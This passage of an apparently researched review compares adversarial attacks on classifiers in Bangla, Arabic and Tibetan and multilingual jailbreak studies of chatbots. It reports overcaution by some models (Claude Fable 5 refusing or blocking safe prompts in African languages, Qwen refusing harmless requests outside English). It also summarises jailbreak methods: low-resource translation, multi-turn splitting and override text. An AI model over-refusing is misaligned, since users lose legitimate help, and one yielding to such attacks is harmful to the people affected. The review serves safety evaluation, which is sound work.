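It is also unclear how much adversarial training helped. Training on all the attacks worked better than training on paraphrases alone, and reduced BAE's success rate from 56.2% to 51.7%. But Ahmed and colleagues had not yet run the same tests on classifiers without adversarial training. Their only results without it are for a single BanglaBERT classifier, on which paraphrasing succeeded about 13% of the time and back-translation 14% to 18%. The average success rates were higher on the adversarially trained BanglaBERT classifiers, at 16.3% for paraphrasing and 23.4% for back-translation. The datasets differ, so this doesn't show that the training did harm, but it doesn't show a benefit either. The word-swap attack, however, succeeded 26% to 31% of the time on the classifier without adversarial training and never on the BanglaBERT classifiers with it.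 All the results come from a single training run per model, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

### Six attacks on Arabic

Arabic has far more digital text than Bangla or Tibetan, but its classifiers fail too. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five models to label tweets as positive or negative. They used about 14,700 tweets for training and 1,080 for testing, written in Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects.

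Three of the attacks change characters, by adding vowel marks, swapping letters that look alike or imitating the spelling of another dialect. Two change words, starting with those that most influence the model, and replace either ordinary words with synonyms or conjunctions with similar conjunctions. The last attack paraphrases the whole sentence. The table shows each model's accuracy in percent:

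| Model | No attack | Vowel marks | Look-alike letters | Dialect spelling | Synonyms | Conjunctions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 | 0 | 91 | 81 | 36 | 14 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 94 | 86 | 97 | 60 | 97.5 | 14 |
| CaMeLBERT | 95 | 15 | 17 | 64 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 22 |
| mBERT | 87 | 45 | 48 | 65 | 47.8 | 83 | 28 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 | 73 | 80 | 50 | 55 | 11 |

A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. Vowel marks hardly affect MARBERT but lower AraBERT's score by 92 points. Synonyms lower MARBERT's score by 39 points and AraBERT's by only 13. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT handles altered letters well because its original training data included tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts.

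The vulnerability to vowel marks is alarming but probably easy to fix. Everyday Arabic mostly leaves out short vowels, and the tweets used to train the models for this task had no vowel marks. If an attack only adds marks, a program can delete them and recover the original tweet exactly. Adversarial training raised AraBERT's accuracy on tweets with added marks only from 2% to 22.6%. Deleting marks would lose information where writers use them to tell words apart, but that matters little when classifying tweets by sentiment.

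The paraphrase results are harder to believe. The character and word attacks tailor their edits to each model, but all five models received the same paraphrases. Their accuracy still fell to between 11% and 28%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. That could be because many of the paraphrases changed the sentiment, or because the set contains mainly paraphrases that had already fooled a model. The program that produced them was built to summarize, and they differ from the originals in 83% of their text on average. Alajmi and colleagues report automatic similarity scores but no check by human readers.

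The Arabic test of adversarial training is better designed than the Bangla one because it compares the same models before and after the training. Accuracy on paraphrases rose to between 48% and 67%, and XLM-T's accuracy on synonyms rose from 50% to 78%. The gains against changed characters were mostly smaller. CaMeLBERT's accuracy on look-alike letters, for instance, rose from 17% to 34%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered tweets by 1 to 2 points and took 25% to 40% longer.

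### Letters that look alike, and characters nobody sees

Some weaknesses depend on the script. In Arabic, the letters ج, ح and خ differ only by a dot. Tibetan and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, are abugidas (each syllable is built around a consonant, with the vowel attached to it). They also have many pairs of easily confused letters, so two different syllables can look almost the same. When a letter or syllable is swapped for a similar-looking one, people often don't notice, but the classifier receives a different string of characters.

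Encoding creates a second problem. Computers store each character as a number, and characters that look identical, such as the Latin x and the Cyrillic х, can have different numbers. China's national standards define two coded character sets for Tibetan, a basic one from 1997 and extensions from 2006 and 2008, so the same Tibetan text can be encoded in more than one way. Cao and colleagues also mention the zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that controls how neighboring letters connect. Persian uses it in many prefixes, suffixes and compound words, but it has no function in most other languages.

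Developers can remove many of these differences by converting text to a standard form before classifying it, but the right conversion depends on the language. Deleting every invisible character would do no harm in English but would misspell ordinary Persian words. Cao and colleagues list the encoding problems as possible sources of attacks but don't measure how often they fool a classifier.

The measurements for look-alike letters come from heavily altered texts. In the Arabic study, the attack changed 18% to 45% of the text on average, depending on the model. A reader who might miss one misplaced dot in a tweet will certainly notice a dozen. The Tibetan benchmark accepts changes to at most 10% of the text, so its filter would have rejected the typical Arabic example before any annotator saw it.

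### How many fooled labels were really mistakes?

Without a human check, an attack can count as a success when it has only changed the meaning of the text. Ahmed and colleagues point out that their similarity scores can be too high for very short Bangla sentences, and one of the successful paraphrases they print changed the meaning. They have not yet had people check the rest.

The figure of around 90% from AdvGLUE, the English benchmark mentioned earlier, is less damning than it seems because it includes examples that may have been valid. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial GLUE* that automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they fooled only one of the test models or changed too many words. An example that fools only one model can still be valid. Of the examples that reached human annotators, 30% to 40% were rejected because fewer than four out of five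 people agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because people agreed on a different label from the original. People therefore still rejected a large share of the examples they saw, between 50% and 70%.

Other studies of English give lower or similar estimates, depending on how strict the test is. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults labeled original and attacked texts. They correctly labeled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the attacked texts, so the attacks raised their error rate by about 17 percentage points. Four of the nine attacks produced texts that did not differ significantly from the originals. Even people find it hard to write valid examples. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), other raters judged that only 58% of the human-written examples that flipped a classifier's label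 kept the intended sentiment.

These results suggest how far the Bangla and Arabic figures could fall after a human check. If readers would also relabel 28% of the Bangla texts with which BAE fooled the classifiers, its success rate would drop from 54.2% to about 39%. Nobody has measured the share in Bangla, so it could be higher or lower, but a 39% success rate against hardened classifiers would still show a serious weakness.

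### Ordinary spelling and dialect

Attack success rates are a poor guide to how often a classifier fails its everyday users. An attack picks the most damaging change it can find. Most people who write unusual text do so without regard to the classifier, because they make typing errors, spell words as they pronounce them or write in a script that suits their keyboard.

The dialect-spelling test by Alajmi and colleagues comes closest to ordinary variation. It replaces letters so that a tweet resembles the spelling of a different Arabic-speaking region, especially in masculine and feminine pronouns. MARBERT lost 2 points of accuracy and AraBERT 3, but XLM-T lost 14, mBERT 22 and CaMeLBERT 31. Training on dialects does not explain the pattern, since CaMeLBERT's original training data included dialects and AraBERT's was mainly Modern Standard Arabic, yet CaMeLBERT lost ten times as much. Developers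 therefore can't assume that a model trained on dialect texts will handle dialect spelling, and have to test it.

The test only approximates real dialect writing, because a program changed 17% to 37% of the text and real speakers would probably spell their own dialect more consistently. Still, the losses of 14 points or more mean that some models could serve speakers of certain dialects noticeably worse, even without an attacker.

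Formatting matters in Tibetan as well, though less. One of the news collections that Cao and colleagues used had spaces between syllables instead of the tsheg. They trained the base-size CINO model on versions with spaces, with nothing between syllables and with the tsheg. Its accuracy was 66.2%, 66.0% and 67.6% on titles, and 73.8%, 74.4% and 76.0% on full articles. Using the tsheg therefore raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points with almost no extra work.

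People often write Bangla words in Latin letters. One social media comment in destroR contains "pagol", meaning "mad", in a sentence otherwise written in Bangla script. When the paraphrasing program converted the word to Bangla script and added a word for "a", the classifier gave the comment a different label. A single example can't show how common such failures are, and Ahmed and colleagues leave a proper test of romanized Bangla to future work.

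### Why the rates don't rank the languages

The results of 98% for Tibetan, 54% for Bangla and losses of up to 94 points for Arabic are not comparable, so they do not establish that Tibetan classifiers are the most fragile. The Tibetan and Arabic figures come from undefended classifiers and the Bangla figure from hardened ones. An attacker can choose from 11 wrong labels in the Tibetan news-topic test, compared with two in the Bangla test and one in the Arabic test. The Tibetan sentiment sentences are translations from Chinese, while the Arabic and Bangla texts were written by speakers of those languages.

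The limits on the attacks are just as important. TSAttacker allows an angle of 45 degrees between syllables, while destroR requires a similarity score of 0.7, and these limits can't be converted into each other. The size of an edit also depends on the unit used to count it. Against the base-size CINO model, TSAttacker changes an average of 1.6 syllables, or 5.1 letters, per title, so a limit of two edits would allow much more change in a syllable-based test than in a letter-based one.

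Differences between models could also be larger than any difference between languages. When the same kind of attack added vowel marks to the same Arabic tweets, AraBERT was left with 2% accuracy and MARBERT with 94%. A study that tested only one of these models would have suggested that Arabic classifiers are either almost always fooled or hardly ever fooled.

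## Do chatbots refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages?

Most chatbots refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and on what researchers count as a failure. Estimates range from a few percentage points to more than 60, and some models do worst in English.

### The first measurements

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They translated the answers back into English and labeled each one as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. People usually quote a figure of 79% for low-resource languages.

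The 79% counts a request if at least one of four low-resource translations got through, so it describes an attacker who has four tries. In a single low-resource language, GPT-4 engaged with between 16% and 53% of the requests, 35% on average. With only one language, the gap with English was about 34 points instead of 78, which is still very large. Four tries also raised the rate in high-resource languages, from an average of 3% to 11%. The extra tries helped so much because different requests got through in different low-resource languages. The combined rate would have been only 53% if every request that got through in any of the four had also got through in the one with the highest rate, and 84% if success in one language had been unrelated to success in the others.

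Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, relied on people to translate their requests. They took 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming collection published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource tiers. Other native speakers then checked a sample, with a target pass rate of more than 97%. The result was MultiJail, the widely used test set mentioned earlier. The table shows the unsafe response rates in percent:

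| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to get harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones, a group that excludes English in their study. The rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages is about 11 times the English rate for GPT-4 and 24 times for ChatGPT. These ratios are unstable because the English rates come from only two or three unsafe answers out of 315.

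The two teams tested the same version of GPT-4, but their averages for low-resource languages are 35% and 10%. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of languages. Both teams tested Bengali and got similar results, 13.3% and 12.7%. But Yong, Menghini and Bach put Bengali in their middle tier, and their low-resource group consists of languages with less digital text, such as Zulu and Guarani.

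### Ten models in 79 languages

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, published in October 2026, Migone ran a much wider test, covering ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model answered safely in English, the mean share that got an unsafe answer after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across the models. Migone excluded requests that a model answered unsafely in English, because an unsafe answer to the translated version would not be evidence that translation made the model less safe.

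This conditional rate is different from the cross-lingual safety gap. The following table is an invented example in which two models each receive 100 harmful requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 90 | 50 |
| Of those, unsafe after translation | 27 | 14 |
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 50 |
| Of those, still unsafe after translation | 8 | 36 |
| Conditional rate | 27/90 = 30% | 14/50 = 28% |
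| Unsafe response rate in English | 10% | 50% |
| Unsafe response rate after translation | 35% | 50% |
| Cross-lingual safety gap | 25 points | 0 points |

Translation does not make Model B less safe overall, because 14 of its answers changed from safe to unsafe and another 14 changed from unsafe to safe. Its conditional rate is still almost the same as Model A's, because that rate leaves out the answers that changed from unsafe to safe.

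A chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so some answers would change even without translation. If a model answered every request unsafely 20% of the time by chance, its conditional rate would be 20% in any language, even if someone asked the same questions in English again. A conditional rate of 21.9% to 44.4% therefore doesn't mean that translation raises the unsafe response rate by that much.

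The conditional rate is also a poor basis for ranking models. Migone calculated it from the same responses using three versions of the condition, all estimates of the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

The invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose Model A's 90 safe requests include all 50 of Model B's. Model A's rate then also covers 40 requests that Model B failed in English, which are probably harder. If 22 of Model A's 27 failures are among those 40, only 5 are among the 50 requests that both models answered safely in English. Counting only those 50, Model A's rate falls from 30% to 10% while Model B's stays at 28%, so Model A goes from slightly worse than Model B to much better.

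Migone also found that the unsafe answers are concentrated in certain language families, which are broadly the same across the ten models. This similarity could come from the translated prompts that every model was given rather than from the languages themselves. Machine translation into some languages produces garbled or repetitive text, and a bad translation can distort all ten models' results in the same way. Differences between models are stronger evidence, because translation quality can't easily explain why one model fails where another doesn't. These differences remained significant under every control that Migone applied.

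Translation quality seems to matter less when people translate the prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used MultiJail's human translations and found that overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder individual prompts became in another language, though a few severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme cases.

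Migone has a commercial interest in the subject as vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data for AI (Welo Data, 2026). The company gains customers if developers believe their models are unsafe in other languages. However, Migone's paper reports the problems with the rankings and the translations, which make its headline result less dramatic.

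The test is also older than the paper. Welo Data (2025) announced results for ten models in 79 languages in a November 2025 press release. This is almost certainly the same test, so the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) took prompts from existing collections, including MultiJail, and used an automated grader to label about 210,000 answers. The company divided the models into four groups by how far the unsafe response rate rose between English and the low-resource languages. The rise was 20 to 25 percentage points in one group but less than 6 in another, whose models were often unsafe in every language. If this publication and the previous one describe the same test, the models in the group with the smaller rise resemble Model B, which had a small gap and a conditional rate of at least 21.9%.

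Welo Data reports that all nine models on its public leaderboard became less safe outside English. This is weaker evidence because the company chose the 50 prompts to maximize the gap between English and low-resource languages, and gave priority to languages where the gap had been largest.

Automated grading adds further uncertainty. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) graded the same answers in the original language and again after machine translation into English. For one model in one African language, the share of answers graded unsafe fell from 41.9% in the original to 14.3% in translation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a ten-language test by several governments in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). LLM judges differed materially from human experts in several of those languages. Welo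 Data reports high agreement between its grader and human experts, but this may not hold equally in all 79 languages.

### One model, three gaps

The small test from September 2026 described earlier, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a much lower rate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, gave no unsafe answers in English, but 9.3% of its answers across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. Since every English answer was safe, 9.3% is also the conditional rate. Requests that came with background text led to 24 unsafe answers out of 125, compared with 11 out of 250 for requests without it.

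In a statistical test, the probability of a difference from English this large arising by chance was about 0.1%. That somewhat overstates the certainty, because the test counts the 375 translations as separate requests when they are 75 requests in five languages. A bigger limitation is that nobody checked the guard model's grading. Translation errors are probably not the main problem, since requiring two translation programs to agree changed the rate in any one language by at most 2.4 percentage points.

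Other researchers found larger gaps in the same model. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) covers English and 11 other languages. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested 18 languages in four tiers. The three studies define failure differently:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Better-resourced languages | Other languages |
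|---|---|---|---|
| *A Translational Note* | An answer that a guard model labels unsafe | 0% (English) | 7% to 11% |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety* | A harmful request that the model does not refuse | 2.5% (English) | 19.4% (Bengali), 30.5% (Turkish) |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Any answer that a guard model does not class as a refusal | About 8% (top tier, including English) | Over 70% (two lowest tiers) |

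Some answers are neither refusals nor harmful, so counting refusals will usually produce a larger gap than counting harmful answers. Ifebi and colleagues excluded answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would pass that filter. The studies also used different requests, so the definitions don't explain all of the variation in their results. Turkish has far more digital text than Bengali but a higher failure rate in the middle row, which suggests that other factors matter besides the amount of data.

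A second model in the middle study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but it refused 13.0% to 23.7% of harmless requests in the other languages, compared with 6.4% in English.

### Mixed languages and other scripts

The tests so far used requests written entirely in one language and its usual script. But many people mix languages or type in Latin letters, as Bangla speakers often do. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that mixing languages is ordinary in much of Africa.

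Ifebi and colleagues tested three small open models on harmful requests that mixed languages or were transliterated into Latin letters. When a program mixed English with another language in the requests, the models failed to refuse a substantial share of them in every resource tier, including in languages where they usually refused fully translated requests. Transliteration had its largest effect on better-resourced languages that don't normally use Latin letters. In several of these, the models refused most requests in the usual script but very few in Latin letters.

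The transliteration results need checking, though. One of the languages is already written in Latin letters, so converting its script should change little, yet Qwen's failure rate in that language fell from 75% to zero. That probably reflects a flaw in the conversion or the grading. As before, some of the answers counted as failures may have been useless to an attacker.

Earlier studies of mixed-language prompts are even less informative about ordinary users. Lemofouet and colleagues cite one in which such prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. But *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reports that the attack translated pieces of each prompt into different languages at random, which no speaker would do.

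Other results show smaller effects. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports how refusals by four models changed depending on which part of a request was in another language. The estimated effects ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 points for Spanish and −0.5 to 5.3 points for Chinese. Of the eight estimates, only the 13.7 points for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish was clearly more than chance. Spanish and Chinese are high-resource languages, so the effects could be larger in low-resource languages.

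People who mix languages or write in Latin letters may well get weaker protection, but these studies can't show how much weaker. The studies used programs to produce the mixed and transliterated requests, and programs don't switch languages or spell words the way speakers do.

### Plain requests and determined attackers

Commercial chatbots now refuse most plain harmful requests, even in low-resource languages. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 requests from MultiJail to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Every model gave harmful responses least often in English, but only DeepSeek-V3 gave them more than 10% of the time in any language, with a maximum of 17.4%. With so few requests, the differences between languages could be due to chance. Marx and Dunaiski also kept only the requests that had survived machine translation best, so the results don't reflect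 typical translations.

The models gave harmful responses much more often when the harmful goal was spread over several messages. The rates were 53–84% in English and 60–78% in Afrikaans. They were lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but the models also gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in those languages. Native speakers who corrected the translations and adapted to the model's replies got harmful answers in 76% of conversations, averaged over all five languages, compared with 60% for the automated version. Low rates in machine-translated tests can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against a fluent speaker.

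Deng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2023. When they added an English text designed to override safety training, GPT-4's unsafe response rate rose to 28% in English and averaged 41% in the other nine languages. That average is about 1.4 times the English rate, compared with 6 times without the added text. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025), which tested six models in ten languages, reports that in high-resource languages the models were safer with plain requests but more vulnerable to adversarial ones.

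Elaborate attacks can succeed less often in lower-resource languages, likely in part because a model has to understand an attack before it can comply. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four small models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English but 52.7% of the time in four lower-resource languages, where they often failed to understand the request.

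### Has the gap shrunk since 2023?

*A Translational Note* compares its result with the 79% from 2023 and attributes the drop to two more years of safety training. That comparison is misleading because the 79% is for an attacker who could choose among four languages, while the newer result is for a single language. The two studies also used different models and requests.

MultiJail allows a better comparison, since Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompts to later models. They tested 61 configurations, meaning models combined with settings that control how much their answers vary, and asked each question ten times. Over all ten languages, including English, the 2023 results of Deng and colleagues average 9.2% for ChatGPT and 5.5% for GPT-4. The later configurations gave unsafe answers at these rates:

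| Model family | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3% to 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% to 3.0% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2% to 6.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5% to 11.8% |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3% to 28.1% |

Most of these rates are better than ChatGPT's in 2023, but OpenAI's later models are not clearly better than GPT-4 was. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges and settings, and many of the later models are small, cheap versions. It suggests a modest improvement on plain requests, much smaller than a drop from 79% to 9%.

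These averages also combine models with opposite patterns. GPT models were often least safe in a low-resource language, but 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok one, were least safe in English.

Published tests do not yet cover the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models Zhang and colleagues tested include Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all lighter models built for speed. *AfriGuard* (October 2026) reports figures for newer models, but only as LLM judges. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgment, or had it blocked, for 3.4% of safe prompts in English and 10.8% in ten African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol judged every safe prompt in all eleven languages. These results suggest that Claude Fable 5 is overcautious in African languages, but they don't show how often any of the three models would give a harmful answer.

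For plain requests, the evidence suggests a gap of a few percentage points in many commercial models and of ten or more in some small open ones. The gap has probably narrowed since 2023, but no one has repeated the same test on successive models with the same judge. Further progress isn't guaranteed as models improve. A model that understands Yoruba better can recognize more harmful requests in it, but can also give more useful answers to the ones it fails to refuse.

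## Does a harmless answer show safety or a failure to understand?

A chatbot that gives few harmful answers in a language may be refusing harmful requests, or it may not understand them. To distinguish these cases in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, Anyanwu and colleagues' October 2026 study had native speakers judge whether the models understood the requests as well as whether the answers were harmful. Three of the six models gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, mainly because they understood so little Yoruba.

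### Six models in Yoruba and Pidgin

The study uses 400 harmful requests, 100 in each of four categories: hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. Anyanwu and colleagues adapted 172 of them from English collections and wrote the other 228 for Nigeria, on topics such as false political claims on WhatsApp. A linguist corrected a machine translation of the requests into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated them into Pidgin from scratch. Six models answered every request once. The results come from a sample of 2,160 graded answers, 120 for each model in each language.

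Two native speakers per language graded the answers, and a third person settled disagreements. They counted an answer as harmful if, for example, it gave usable instructions for something dangerous or invented a statement by a real politician. They counted a request as understood if the answer dealt with its content, even if the answer was in English, and as not understood if the answer was incoherent, off topic or a repetition of the request. The refusal, unsafe response and comprehension rates are shares of all 120 answers.

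Each cell gives the percentages for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order:

| Model | Refused | Unsafe | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
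| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |

Aya 101's unsafe response rate was 25% in Yoruba and 60% in English, but its comprehension rate was also lower in Yoruba, at 28% compared with 68%. It refused none of the Yoruba requests, and it answered one with a Yoruba greeting repeated over and over. Dividing the unsafe response rate by the comprehension rate gives a rough idea of how often a model responds unsafely when it understands a request. Anyanwu and colleagues don't report this ratio, but it works out to about 0.88 in English and 0.89 in Yoruba from their figures. By this measure, Aya 101 understood less in Yoruba but was no safer.

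GPT-4o mini understood most of the Yoruba requests but almost never refused them, and its unsafe response rate rose from 18% to 41%, the largest gap in the study. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the requests and still refused more than half, so its 6% unsafe response rate is good evidence of safety. Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate of the six models in Yoruba, 1%, but it understood only 8% of the requests, so its rate is weaker evidence of safety.

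The models mostly understood Pidgin better than Yoruba, and the evidence of a real safety gap is clearer in Pidgin. Nearly all of the increase in unsafe responses from English to Pidgin came from requests for cultural stereotypes. Averaged over the six models, the unsafe response rate for these requests rose from 26% in English to 44% in Pidgin, although comprehension was similar (91% and 86%). The rate in each of the other three categories changed by 5 points or less.

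### Small samples and uneven coding

With only 120 answers per model and language, chance can produce fairly large gaps. Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe response rate was 12 points higher in Pidgin than in English, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 12 points. GPT-4o mini's gap of 23 points in Yoruba is almost certainly real, though its true size could range from about 12 to 34 points. Gemini's small gaps could be due to chance.

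The comprehension rates are also questionable, probably because annotators treated refusals inconsistently. They rated GPT-4o mini as understanding 50% of the requests in English and 72% in Yoruba, which is hard to believe. The model refused 47% of the English requests, so its rate would be about 50% if annotators counted nearly all of those refusals as not understood. Gemini refused 69% and still scored 98%, so they must have counted nearly all of its refusals as understood. The Aya 101 comparison still holds because that model refused only 5% of the English requests. Recoding all of them would leave its English ratio between about 0.82 and 0.95.

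The ratio is only a rough guide because annotators scored harm and comprehension separately. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of requests but understood only 8%, which would put the ratio above 1. The model sometimes repeated requests word for word, and a repeated insult may count as harmful even if the model did not understand it.

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the study can't show how today's leading models behave in Yoruba, but it does show that an unsafe response rate can be misleading on its own.

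### Newer models and a direct test of comprehension

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on requests in English and African languages. They sort answers into harmful, refused and "deflected", which covers everything that neither refuses nor fulfills the request. These are the averages for 16 models:

| | English | Six African languages |
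|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The unsafe response rate hardly changes, but refusals fall by 15 points and deflected answers replace them. *AfriGuard* describes the same pattern in ten African languages as "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model fails to help because its command of the language is inadequate.

Deflection doesn't reliably show that a model failed to understand a request, because a model can also deflect requests it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the requests in English, which it surely understood, and 44% in the African languages. Language plausibly explains only the 22-point increase, and perhaps not all of it.

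*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested comprehension by asking models to summarize, in English, the goal of each harmful request. Four small models got 99.2% of the goals right when the request was in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% when it was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. Six larger or commercial models got 60.1% to 94.7% right in those four languages.

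In the main experiment, the models could open a web page that helped with the harmful goal, so unsafe response rates were high. For requests that the small models understood, the rate was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the four other languages. For requests that they misunderstood in the other languages, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in those languages. The apparent gain in safety therefore came mostly from misunderstood requests. But more than half of these requests still led to harmful answers, perhaps because the web page was in English and supplied what the model had missed.

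An automated audit labelled 70% of the small models' harmless answers in English as genuine refusals, compared with 23% to 44% in the four lower-resource languages. No human checked these labels.

### How answers are graded

The simplest way to grade answers is to search them for phrases such as "I cannot assist". This keyword matching takes little effort, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the ten-language test by several governments mentioned earlier, reports that models often avoid a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite. Anyanwu and colleagues used keywords in all three languages to flag likely refusals, which annotators then confirmed. The keywords could have missed an unusually worded refusal in Yoruba, so the refusal rates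 of zero may be slightly too low.

Most large studies use an LLM judge instead. How well judges agree with people varies a great deal:

- For Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement of 0.81 to 0.84 on whether an answer is safe, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- *IndicSafe* (2026) reports an average of about 0.64 for GPT-4o on 3,000 answers, partly in other South Asian languages. Its judge had to choose among four labels, which makes agreement harder.
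- In the test by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose the same one of three labels as native speakers for 80% of answers in Swahili, 61% in Yoruba and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 70% and 68% over six African languages, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.
- Vij and colleagues found that judge and humans disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili.

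Judges can therefore work well in some languages with little data and badly in some with a lot. One study also isn't enough to declare a judge reliable in a language. Even in Swahili, the judge failed to recognize a refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

### How a judge can hide or invent a gap

Suppose that a share h of a model's answers is harmful, and that the judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The measured unsafe response rate is then

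s × h + f × (1 − h).

If 10% of answers are harmful in English and 20% in another language, and the judge is perfect in English but catches only half of the harmful answers in the other language, both measured rates are 10% and the gap disappears. If the true rate is 10% in both languages, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless ones in the second language, the measured rate there is 19%, which creates a false gap of 9 points.

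Both kinds of error occur in practice. In the joint government test, human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable. The judge caught 41 of these and flagged none of the acceptable ones, so it agreed with the annotators on 90% of the answers but reported only about half the rate of harm they found. Judges often missed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so they might have disagreed with it more often if they had worked independently.

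The small gap that Akinode and colleagues measured could be an illusion of this kind. They had native speakers grade answers from five of the models to the same 50 requests in six African languages, and the graders found 33% of the answers harmful. On the full set of requests, the GPT-4.1 judge rated an average of only 18% of those five models' answers harmful, the same as in English. The 50 requests may have been harder than average, and nobody graded the English answers by hand, so the size of the hidden gap is unknown.

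Automatic grading can report a safety gap between languages that doesn't exist. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a judge labeled an English answer safe and its Hindi translation unsafe because the translation lacked a warning, although the original lacked it too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) may contain a larger error. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, but an automatic classifier graded those answers after machine translation into English. When native speakers graded the same model for Anyanwu and colleagues, they found that 11% of its answers were harmful and that it understood 8% of the requests. The two studies used different requests, but a model that understands so little Yoruba is unlikely to comply with most requests in it.

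Some grading instructions count a failure to understand as a safe answer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) told its judges to mark incoherent or nonsensical answers as safe. The judges agreed with human graders about 94% of the time on whether an answer was harmful, but this agreement doesn't show whether the harmless answers were refusals or gibberish. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* has a separate "invalid" label, but reports only the unsafe response rates.

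Researchers often don't check LLM judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges for various tasks. Eight didn't compare the judges' output with human or reference labels, and three of those eight judged answers in low-resource languages. Others made the comparison only in English or in a few of the languages they covered.

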